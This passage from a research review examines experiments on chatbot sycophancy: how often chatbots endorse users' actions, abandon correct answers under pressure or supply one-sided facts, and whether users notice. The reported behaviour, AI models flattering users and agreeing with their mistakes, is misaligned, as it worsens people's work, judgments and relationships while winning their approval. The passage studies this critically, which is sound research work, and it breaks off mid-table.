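The paper's headline figure is that 71 per cent of students (the 17 in the last four rows) did not notice the sycophancy. Its introduction wrongly describes these students as detecting no differences between the chatbots, since five of them did describe a difference.

Even the more careful version is only a rough estimate. With 24 students, a 95 per cent interval for the share of similar students who would notice runs from about 15 to 49 per cent. The estimate also depends on what counts as noticing. The student in the "tone" row said that the corrective chatbot focused more on "truth and reality", which sounds a lot like noticing sycophancy. The number who noticed ranges from 3 of the 24, if only remarks about agreeableness count, to 12, if any reported difference does.

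The answers also depended on what students chose to mention. Many first said that they had noticed nothing, then listed differences when the interviewer asked them to think harder. Asking "Which chatbot agreed with you more?" would probably have drawn more correct answers, although students who guessed would be right about half the time. Without a question like that, researchers can't calculate the students' sensitivity as signal-detection theory defines it.

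The students had an advantage over ordinary users, who rarely have an unusually corrective chatbot to compare with their own. But they had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and many could describe overly agreeable chatbots from everyday life. The 29 per cent who noticed is therefore a result from one short session, not the share of people who can ever recognise sycophancy.

Bo and colleagues also cite the students' ratings, which did not differ significantly between the two chatbots in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. The paper's opening figure describes the chatbots as "rated equally", but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the ratings were equal. The researchers chose a sample of 24 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The chance of detecting a difference half that size is less than one in three.

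Three of the eight ratings did differ. Students said that the sycophantic chatbot gave them fewer alternative ideas, that their model had improved less with it, and that they had been less engaged. These results are also fragile. Their *p*-values lie between 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers apparently did not adjust them for testing eight ratings at once. With that adjustment, none would be statistically significant. But the rating for improvement makes sense, because the students could see their model's scores while they worked. They probably had some idea that things had gone worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but most of them did not know why.

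### Blaming their own questions

Many students who saw a difference thought they had caused it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student whom the researchers counted as noticing the sycophancy was unsure, saying that the chatbot "just validated my ideas, but it could have been the way I prompted".

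These explanations were reasonable. Each student had used the two chatbots on different code, so a change in the replies could have come from the task. The student who blamed the lack of open-ended questions was partly right, because the researchers had found that such questions made the chatbots behave much more alike. But bad questions can't explain the overall difference in results, because students asked both chatbots questions containing misconceptions about equally often, and the corrective one corrected them. An individual student could not have known this, because she never saw how the other chatbot would have answered her question.

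Sycophantic agreement differs from many other software faults. A user whose program crashes has reason to suspect the program, but when a chatbot does exactly what she suggested and the result is poor, her suggestion looks like the cause. The less she knows about the subject, the more plausible that explanation seems and the less able she is to check it.

The students who did notice seem to have understood only part of what had happened. Bo and colleagues report that they described how the chatbots differed but did not comment on whether the difference had affected their work, or identify moments when the sycophancy had led them to over-rely on the chatbot. The interviewers may not have asked about this directly, but fewer than seven students appear to have connected the chatbot's agreement with the harm to their work.

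### Whether noticing helped

At least two of the seven had become over-reliant themselves, including the student who said "I just follow the chatbot". Both told the interviewer that the sycophantic chatbot had gone along with their ideas. They may have realised this only after using both chatbots, when it was too late to help. Because the interview came last, there is no way to tell when they realised it.

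Bo and colleagues tested whether five things predicted noticing: knowledge of machine learning, everyday chatbot use, the combination of those two, how much more a student's beliefs had improved with the corrective chatbot than with the sycophantic one, and how much better the student thought the corrective task had gone. None was a statistically significant predictor, but only seven students noticed, so the test had little chance of finding an effect. If one student lost ten points more in belief accuracy to the sycophantic chatbot than another did, the results are compatible with the first student's odds of noticing being anywhere from about a fifth of the second's to about double. That leaves open whether students who noticed were harmed less, and the analysis did not include F1 scores.

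The researchers suspected that frequent chatbot users might have ways of detecting sycophancy and working around it. The sycophantic chatbot made beliefs 21.6 points less accurate among students who used chatbots less, but only an estimated 4 points or so less accurate among heavy users. But heavy users were not significantly more likely to describe the sycophancy. Perhaps they had learnt to discount a chatbot's approval without describing it as sycophantic. The estimated difference between the two groups is only about twice its standard error, in a sample of 24, so another study might easily fail to find it.

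### When agreement was obvious

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to be "excessively agreeable" and never contradict the user. Participants gave their own answer, checked it with the chatbot, then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

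With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version. The difference could simply mean that people stopped trusting the agreeable chatbot once they learnt it had been wrong. To test this, Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along and didn't tell the other half.

Some people who did not learn the answers also noticed that the chatbot tended to agree with them. About 25 people had the agreeable version and did not learn the answers, and 16 of them used and followed it to the end. Fifteen of these 16 said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. At least 12 of the roughly 25, or nearly half, therefore recognised the agreement without any feedback. Some of those who had stopped using the chatbot may have recognised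 it as well.

A trust questionnaire would have missed much of this. Trust fell significantly among people who learnt the correct answers. The others' trust did not change significantly (*p* = 0.26), even though many of them wrote that the chatbot was unreliable.

The 12 people who kept following a chatbot that they considered a yes-man may have simply ignored it. In this task, following the chatbot meant keeping one's own first answer, so someone who ignored it completely would have given the same answer. Carro does not report how many final answers were correct in each group, so the experiment measures awareness of sycophancy but not harm.

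This task made the chatbot's agreement unusually easy to notice because people knew they were often guessing. Suppose someone makes three guesses and thinks each has a one-in-three chance of being right. A well-informed, honest chatbot would confirm all three only 1 time in 27, while one that always agrees would do so every time. By the reasoning in the previous section, three confirmations are 27-to-1 evidence that the chatbot is a sycophant. The students repairing code had no such clear expectation of how often they would be right, because several of their ideas could have been reasonable and they had no list of possible answers.

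The style of the replies was another clue. Carro told the chatbot to be positive and enthusiastic and to always offer praise, and describes its agreement as highly exaggerated. Participants also had to enter a set prompt that asked the chatbot to consider their beliefs, and some blamed the prompt or the customised version of the chatbot for what they saw. Bo and colleagues, by contrast, tried to keep the tone of their two chatbots similar and mainly varied whether the chatbots agreed with mistakes.

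Carro rejected 70 of 170 participants because they had not followed the instructions or because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. The people who remained in that group therefore saw a chatbot that always agreed, unlike real chatbots. Removing people after they have joined a group can also make the groups less comparable. The experiment provides good evidence that people can recognise blatant agreement on simple questions and that they may dislike it, but little evidence about subtler agreement, which Carro considers more dangerous.

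### Opinions and emails

Naveed and Fain compared a wider range of behaviour by giving the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, and the ordinary version had no instructions about agreement. The mildly sycophantic version was allowed to raise concerns gently, while the strongly sycophantic version was told to agree, and to back down if the user objected.

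| Measure | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Conflicts in which it cleared both sides of blame | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Comparisons in which feedback was warmer if the user liked the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| Discussions after which the user was less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
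| Average improvement in an email, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average number of words added to an email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The first three rows come from automated tests without human users. The instructions changed some kinds of sycophancy much more than others. The strongly sycophantic version was far more likely than the ordinary one to abandon a correct answer, but it was no more likely to favor a piece of work because the user liked it, which the ordinary chatbot already did in almost every case.

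In the first experiment with people, 200 Americans each discussed three policy statements (for example, that a four-day working week should become the standard) with one of the four versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, users rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Its users were also more likely to end a discussion less confident than they had begun it.

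Users reacted to something about the objective version, but it is hard to say what. It was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so they may have disliked its tone. Naveed and Fain never asked users whether the chatbot agreed too much. They did ask whether it had considered several perspectives fairly and whether it had encouraged users to consider other views, which comes closer to measuring whether users noticed sycophancy, but they do not report the results.

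As mentioned earlier, ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, perhaps because there was little to notice. In the automated tests, the two versions differed most in how quickly they gave up correct answers under pressure. The discussions of the four-day week had no correct answer to give up, and they averaged only about three and a half exchanges.

In the second experiment, another 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. They wrote a first draft alone, asked one of the chatbots for feedback at least twice, and made the changes themselves. A language model then graded the drafts without information about which chatbot had commented on them or whether they were first or final versions.

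The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the four versions. After adjustment for first-draft quality, emails written with the strongly sycophantic version scored 0.04 points higher than those written with the ordinary one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.19. If the grades are accurate, strong sycophancy is unlikely to have lowered quality by much more than a tenth of a point. People using the objective version revised more than those using the mildly sycophantic one, adding about eight more words, but their emails were not measurably better.

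That differs sharply from the debugging experiment, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Nearly two thirds of the writers rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones needs no specialist knowledge. The task also came with a list of points to cover, so writers could check their own work. The instructions for all four chatbots told them to help people improve their emails and allowed them to point out problems with grammar, clarity and missing information. This conflicts with the strongly sycophantic version's order never to challenge the user, so that version may have been more useful than its name suggests.

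The "accuracy-approval gap" in the paper's title is therefore different from the gap between harm and awareness. The accuracy figures come from automated tests, the approval ratings from people discussing policy, and the writing scores from a separate group who did not rate the chatbots. Nobody in these experiments is known to have received worse help and approved of it. Naveed and Fain caution that their participants did not knowingly prefer incorrect answers. Their results do support a narrower warning to developers that a chatbot designed to resist pressure can lose approval even when its users are not measurably worse off.

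### Decisions with advice

Research on decisions has begun to measure both what people choose and how they respond to the chatbot. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which sycophantic replies significantly shifted people's AI-assisted choices. It also states that sycophancy does the most damage when users do not notice it. This is plausible, but the debugging study is the only experiment described here that attempted to compare the harm to people who noticed the sycophancy with the harm to those who did not, and only seven of its participants noticed.

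Conlon and Schwardmann had far more data, from 1,500 participants who each made ten decisions. Participants made some decisions without a chatbot, some after talking to an ordinary one, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their initial leaning. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not that the difference was sycophancy. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate and also more confident.

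After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been, and they rated the more sycophantic chatbot significantly lower on both. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold. So people responded to the extra sycophancy without anyone pointing it out. Naveed and Fain found no such difference between their ordinary and sycophantic versions, but each of their participants used only one version, with only about 50 people per version. Conlon and Schwardmann had the same people rate both chatbots, with about 5,000 conversations of each kind, so they could detect much smaller differences.

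A lower rating doesn't show that people recognised the sycophancy. The more sycophantic chatbot chose arguments that favoured the user's initial leaning more heavily, so people may have found it less useful because it gave them less new information. They could feel that a conversation had been unhelpful without knowing that the chatbot had taken their side, much as the students sensed that their models had improved less.

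Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the chatbots moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than people who used it less often, which fits the suggestion that experienced users are less vulnerable. When asked about their attitudes to AI, some participants named sycophancy or flattery as a notable downside, but the advice did not affect their choices significantly differently from other participants' choices.

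## Experiments on personal conflicts and political opinions

Unlike the students repairing code, who could watch their model's score, someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her brother off a guest list never gets a score. Experiments on personal conflicts and politics therefore measure what people believe and intend after talking to a chatbot, and how they rate it. They show fairly clearly that a chatbot's approval changes people's judgments and that many people like receiving it. It is harder to tell from the ratings whether people miss the bias or notice it and don't mind.

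### How often chatbots side with the user

Before running experiments on people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). They compared the chatbots' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with advice from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit comments. According to their abstract in *Science*, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

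That figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. People endorsed 39 per cent of the actions on which they took a clear position. A relative increase of 49 per cent would put the chatbots at 58 per cent, while an increase of 49 percentage points would put them at 88 per cent. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* used the relative reading, describing chatbots as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view.

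The second reading is correct. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists how often each chatbot endorsed actions, from 77 per cent for Mistral-7B to 94 per cent for DeepSeek. The chatbots averaged 87 per cent, about 48 percentage points above the human rate, so they endorsed actions 2.2 times as often as people did. The Decoder also gives the gap in percentage points, from 38 to 55 depending on the chatbot.

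These rates leave out most of the replies. The researchers counted only those that openly endorsed or criticised an action, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality in the rest. The same table implies that, across all replies, the chatbots openly endorsed the user's action about 25 per cent of the time and openly criticised it about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 12 and 19 per cent for humans. So the chatbots differed from people most in how rarely they criticised the user's action. This is difficult to notice in a single conversation, because nothing in a reply shows that criticism is missing.

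Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the chatbots said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of these cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The top human comment told him to take his rubbish home, but GPT-4o called his intention to clean up commendable.

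On a third set, of 6,560 statements about deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, the chatbots' endorsement rate averaged 47 per cent, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced these, so current chatbots may behave differently.

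### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the author of a Reddit post, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change.

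In one post, a man described telling his parents about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. His sister-in-law found out and cried for the rest of Christmas. In the sycophantic reply, GPT-4o assured him that he had "handled the situation as cautiously as possible". In the critical reply, which it rewrote to follow the forum's verdict, it told him that he had been inconsiderate.

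A reader could take the sycophantic reply for a balanced opinion because, although it clears the man of blame at once, it also acknowledges that the sister-in-law's distress is normal. The critical reply is more careless. According to the post, the sister-in-law isn't close to her own family, but the reply suggests that she isn't close to the man's family and blames his insensitivity. Participants therefore had some reason to think the critical reply was worse.

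In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathetic.

The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with sycophantic replies than with critical ones. All the scales have seven points except the two for trust, which run from 0 to 7. The figures for warm delivery combine two estimates from the preprint.

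| Rating | Imagined conflict, neutral delivery | Imagined conflict, warm delivery | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived rightness | +2.07 | +2.00 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Repair intent | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.09 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
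| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.26 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who were told they were right felt more in the right and less inclined to repair the relationship. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had already formed opinions about their own conflicts. The 95 per cent interval for the live chat's effect on intent to repair the relationship ran from −0.75 to −0.22. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

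One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot rarely suggested considering the other person's perspective. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, far less often than the critical chatbot. A reply that leaves this out can be entirely accurate and still give the user a one-sided view of her quarrel.

The experiments had no neutral comparison, so the differences in the table could come from approval making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

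The critical chatbot was also biased. It was instructed to condemn whatever the user described, even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case. Participants who trusted this chatbot less may have recognized that it would condemn them regardless of what they said, so their distrust doesn't necessarily show that they preferred flattery to honesty.

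### Does a neutral tone help?

The first experiment tested whether a friendly tone disguises bias and so makes people easier to sway. Half of the 804 participants received replies in a machine-like style, and the other half received the same content in the style of a close friend ("Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong"). The tone made no significant difference to self-perceived rightness or repair intent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy.

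Tone did affect how much people trusted the adviser's integrity. With neutral delivery, sycophantic replies earned 0.61 points more trust than critical ones, but with warm delivery they earned no more. The preprint's estimates suggest that this was partly because warmth raised trust in the critical adviser. The change in sycophancy's effect is imprecisely estimated (interval −1.16 to −0.10), so some advantage may have remained. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people simply trust whoever agrees with them.

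Trust may also be a poor measure of influence. Participants who read warm replies trusted the flattering and critical chatbots about equally, but the two chatbots' replies moved their judgments as far apart as the flattering and critical machine-like replies did.

The second experiment, with 801 people, found a similar separation between how people judged the replies and how the replies affected them. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs. These participants trusted the source more, rated the reply more highly and were more willing to return for advice. The label had no significant effect on how far sycophancy changed participants' belief that they were right or their intention to repair the relationship. People who were sceptical of AI as a source were therefore no better protected, but this scepticism is different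 from noticing that a particular reply is one-sided.

### Did the sycophantic replies seem objective?

Participants in the second experiment also rated how objective their adviser seemed. The main article in *Science* reports that sycophancy had a larger effect on people who rated their adviser as more objective. It gives no average rating for either the sycophantic or the critical replies, so it doesn't show whether people found them equally objective.

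That could mean that seeing through the adviser protected people, but the same result could appear even if nobody can detect sycophancy. The comparison also includes people who read a critical reply, and people who find their adviser objective will probably accept its judgment, whether it flatters or criticizes them. The gap between the flattered and the criticized will therefore be widest among people who find their advisers objective. People also rated the adviser after reading its reply, so those who already thought they were right may have judged it objective because it agreed with them.

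The preprint by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and GPT-4o searched these comments for descriptions of it as objective, unbiased or neutral. It found such descriptions in 7 per cent of comments on the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent of comments on the critical one, and the difference was not significant. The *Science* article states that participants "frequently" called the sycophantic chatbots objective, fair or honest, but by this count such remarks were uncommon.

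We can learn little from the count about how many people noticed sycophancy. In each group, more than nine in ten participants didn't call the AI objective, and the search didn't include remarks that the AI was one-sided or agreed too readily. Counting those remarks in the same comments would have taken almost no extra work and given a rough measure of how many people noticed sycophancy without being prompted.

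Participants would not have been wrong to find the two chatbots in the live experiment equally objective either, because one approved of everybody and the other condemned everybody. If participants failed to notice bias, they failed to notice it in both chatbots.

### Political opinions

On politics, people did distinguish chatbots that agreed with them from those that disagreed, but saw bias only in those that disagreed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

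In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, some with one that questioned their beliefs, and some with an ordinary chatbot. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

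Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to sycophantic chatbots also became more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, although they had been discussing politics. Participants enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones.

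Rathje and colleagues report that participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The researchers had instructed the sycophantic chatbots to agree with users and the disagreeable ones to disagree, whatever the user's opinion. A supporter and an opponent of gun control could each have thought the same sycophantic chatbot was unbiased, even though it had argued opposite sides to them.

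This is better evidence of a blind spot than the 7 and 8 per cent in the conflict experiments, because participants were willing to call a chatbot biased, but only when the bias went against them. The rating may partly measure agreement, though. Someone who believes that the case for gun control is overwhelming will think that a chatbot presenting that case is describing the world accurately. She notices the chatbot's opinion but wrongly assumes that it would have offered the same opinion to her neighbour.

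The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of sycophancy. Some of the sycophantic chatbots supplied facts that supported the user's side, and others only validated the user. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots the same way, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for the enjoyment.

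That result fits the number-rule experiment, in which the choice of examples mattered more than an enthusiastic tone. Compliments affect how much a user enjoys the conversation, so learning to distrust them would not protect her from the part that changes her mind.

### Three weeks with the same chatbot

People have little chance to detect a chatbot's sycophancy in a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that used none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

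Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one separates the effect of approval from the effect of criticism more cleanly than the conflict experiments do. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second AI pass removed any remaining validating language.

The differences were small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). Their preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker (*d* = 0.19). They did not spend measurably less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility.

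Over the three weeks, the sycophantic chatbot also made people significantly more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not increase blame towards the other person or reduce perspective-taking compared with the neutral chatbot. Neither study measured exactly what Cheng and colleagues measured. But the results suggest that some of the large differences in the conflict experiments came from the critical replies, which would make the harm from approval smaller than it appears in the table.

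No participant could have noticed the loss of social satisfaction in her own case. It was a difference of 0.19 points between the averages of two groups, and she could not know how satisfied she would have been with another chatbot. Paying closer attention to the chatbot's replies would not have made her aware of the harm.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and this feeling grew faster with it over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. If people had gradually come to see its sympathy as automatic, the feeling would probably have faded.

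Yet on average, participants who used a validating chatbot could tell that it was validating. At the end of the study, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. Ibrahim and colleagues used these ratings to check whether their instructions to the chatbots had worked, and report that the ratings differed as intended.

### Choosing a chatbot, and why

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 participants to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with each of the three chatbots, which were labelled only A, B and C and presented in random order. Participants then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to.

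Of the three chatbots, 54.6 per cent of participants preferred the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Nearly half preferred one of the two that were not sycophantic (125 and 102 people, as implied by the reported test statistic). Each conversation lasted only three turns.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best. They also mentioned ease of conversation more often than those who chose the challenging one. They were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say their choice gave the most objective advice. Most of them do not seem to have chosen the sycophantic chatbot because they mistook it for the fairest of the three.

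In another of the studies, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They considered validation and recognition of their strengths less important from an AI than from someone close to them (*d* = 0.64). So people may not go to a chatbot looking for approval, even though many like it once they receive it.

People can stay engaged with a less agreeable chatbot even when they rate it lower. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, users rated the objective version lowest on respect but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, an average of 3.57 compared with 3.28 for the strongly sycophantic version.

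### Missing the bias, or liking it

Rathje and colleagues describe people's "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI. Someone might rate a sycophantic chatbot highly out of preference, because she knows it is taking her side and enjoys that, or out of blindness, because she believes its opinion is impartial. The two call for different remedies, because telling people about the bias can help only those who hadn't noticed it.

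Trust, quality ratings and willingness to return can't separate the two, since both explanations predict high scores. Some other measures can:

| Measure | If people miss the bias | If people see it and like it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the chatbot validated or challenged them | Similar ratings for sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Clearly different ratings | Ibrahim and colleagues |
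| How biased or objective it seemed | They call the sycophantic chatbot fair | They call it biased but still like it | Rathje and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues, second experiment |
| Reasons for choosing it after trying others | They cite its objectivity or useful advice | They cite how it made them feel | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Ratings before and after learning how it was instructed | Ratings fall | Ratings stay high | None of these three |
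| Sorting replies into sycophantic and balanced | They do no better than chance | They do well | None of these three |

Participants in the three-week study recognised validation, and those who chose the sycophantic chatbot gave reasons related to feeling understood. This suggests that they noticed the sycophancy and preferred it. But participants who discussed politics called their sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which suggests that they didn't notice it.

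Participants may have noticed the agreement without recognising it as bias. A user can know that a chatbot agrees with her and think it does so because she is right. She would then sincerely report that it validated her, that she enjoyed the conversation and that it was fair. This would reconcile the findings, but they come from different people discussing different subjects, and nobody has yet collected all these answers from the same users.

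After the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, but apparently only as part of the debriefing, without collecting a second round of ratings. A second round would have been a useful test of the preprint's suggestion that people's preferences might shift once they can see the sycophancy, as they do when a confidant turns out to be insincere. Trials of warning labels, which use the same conflict task, test a weaker form of this idea.

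Researchers could get closer to what users fail to see by asking each participant what the chatbot would have told the other person in the quarrel. A participant who quarrelled with her brother has understood the problem if she expects that the chatbot would have sided with him had he typed first, rather than told him he was wrong. She doesn't need to use the word "biased" to show this.

### Why equal ratings are weak evidence

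Even if a study found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot and a critical one as equally objective on average, many of them could still have noticed the difference.

In a hypothetical example, a sycophantic chatbot and a critical one each have 100 users. Forty users of the sycophantic chatbot notice that it is too agreeable and rate its objectivity 3 out of 7, while the other 60 rate it 5. Forty users of the critical chatbot resent the criticism and also rate its objectivity 3, while the other 60 rate it 5. Both chatbots therefore average 4.2, and comparing the averages would not reveal that 40 users noticed the sycophancy, because as many users of the critical chatbot gave equally low ratings for a different reason.

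People also have different standards, and each participant in the conflict experiments saw only one kind of reply, so a 5 from one person may not mean the same as a 5 from another. A measure can also be too crude to detect a difference, which is a particular risk when the measure is whether people happen to mention objectivity.

A detection task avoids much of this because it has right and wrong answers. A reader who flags sycophantic and balanced replies equally often has a sensitivity of zero, whatever standard she uses and whichever replies she prefers. If a group's sensitivity was near zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out much ability, that would be real evidence that the group cannot detect sycophancy.

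Failure on a detection task would be more informative than success. Participants know to look for sycophancy, so those who pass might still overlook it in an ordinary conversation. They also usually judge other people's conversations, and judging their own is probably harder. Comparing users with outside readers of the same conversation addresses this second problem.

### What a prompted chatbot leaves out

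For the imagined conflicts, GPT-4o had reached the approving verdicts without being told to approve. In the live chats about conflicts, the political discussions and the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers used written instructions to produce the sycophancy. Instructions let researchers assign chatbots at random and make sure that every participant in a group receives similar treatment, and they let others repeat the experiment. But instructions also change other aspects of a chatbot's responses besides how much it agrees.

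An ordinary chatbot's approval carries some information because it disputes some of what users say, but approval from a chatbot that must treat every user as justified carries none. Using such a chatbot in an experiment may exaggerate the harm to users who believe it. It may also make the sycophancy easier to notice, because the agreement is constant. In the simulations described earlier, informed users recognised constant sycophancy more easily than the moderate kind. Users who notice sycophancy in the experiment may therefore miss it in an ordinary chatbot.

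Cheng and colleagues checked whether their sycophantic chatbot was realistic by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversation histories. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did, and much more often than the critical one. This is good evidence that the sycophantic chatbot was not unrealistically agreeable, but the histories already contained the experimental chatbot's replies, which could have influenced how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded. The check also compared only how often the chatbots endorsed users, not the reasons and information they gave, which could have been very different.

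The comparison chatbot in the conflict experiments also had instructions, which were to treat all users as morally unacceptable. Companies are unlikely to sell such a product, so these experiments can't show what people would gain by switching from a typical chatbot to a better one. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot is a more plausible alternative, and Rathje and colleagues included an ordinary chatbot in their first two experiments.

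The work of Conlon and Schwardmann most clearly shows the value of testing an ordinary chatbot. Theirs, designed to mimic consumer products, moved people away from their initial leanings on average despite its flattery. The researchers could not have found this if they had tested only chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. Outside the laboratory, a user has to judge advice in which some of the approval is deserved and some of the information is useful, without knowing which parts she would have received if she had held the opposite view.

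## Users compared with outside readers

People who read someone else's chatbot conversation have no pride at stake and nothing to decide. If they can't detect the sycophancy either, the text doesn't reveal it, and users couldn't find it by reading more carefully. If they can detect it but users can't, users miss it because they are the ones the chatbot favours.

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) call this difficulty "sycophancy blindness", meaning that people miss sycophancy in their own conversations that outside readers can see. The term comes from *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*, a paper mainly about remedies. According to a second-hand account, outside readers recognised sycophancy that the users had missed. The account omits who the readers were, what questions they answered and how far their judgments differed from the users'.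 Without those details, the finding is weak evidence on its own, but related research shows how much sycophancy outside readers notice and why a user might notice less.

### What outside readers can see

Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale, a set of eight statements for rating a chatbot's side of a conversation. They first used dictionary definitions and earlier AI research to write 30 statements covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy, including hedging, inauthenticity and deference to authority. Undergraduate research assistants commented on the drafts, and the researchers used ChatGPT to help with the wording.

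In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 excerpts in which a chatbot talked to someone about a stressful situation, then rated how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They had to temporarily set aside the statements about disagreement because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed. They permanently dropped the statements about sincerity because their ratings caused statistical problems. The finished scale therefore doesn't measure insincerity, which two of the five dictionary definitions mention.

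Another 291 people then read one of 16 new conversations, about moral or personal topics. Researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. A further 295 people read a different set from the same pool. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

| Factor | What readers rated, from 1 to 5 | Flattering vs challenging chatbot | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
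|---|---|---|---|---|
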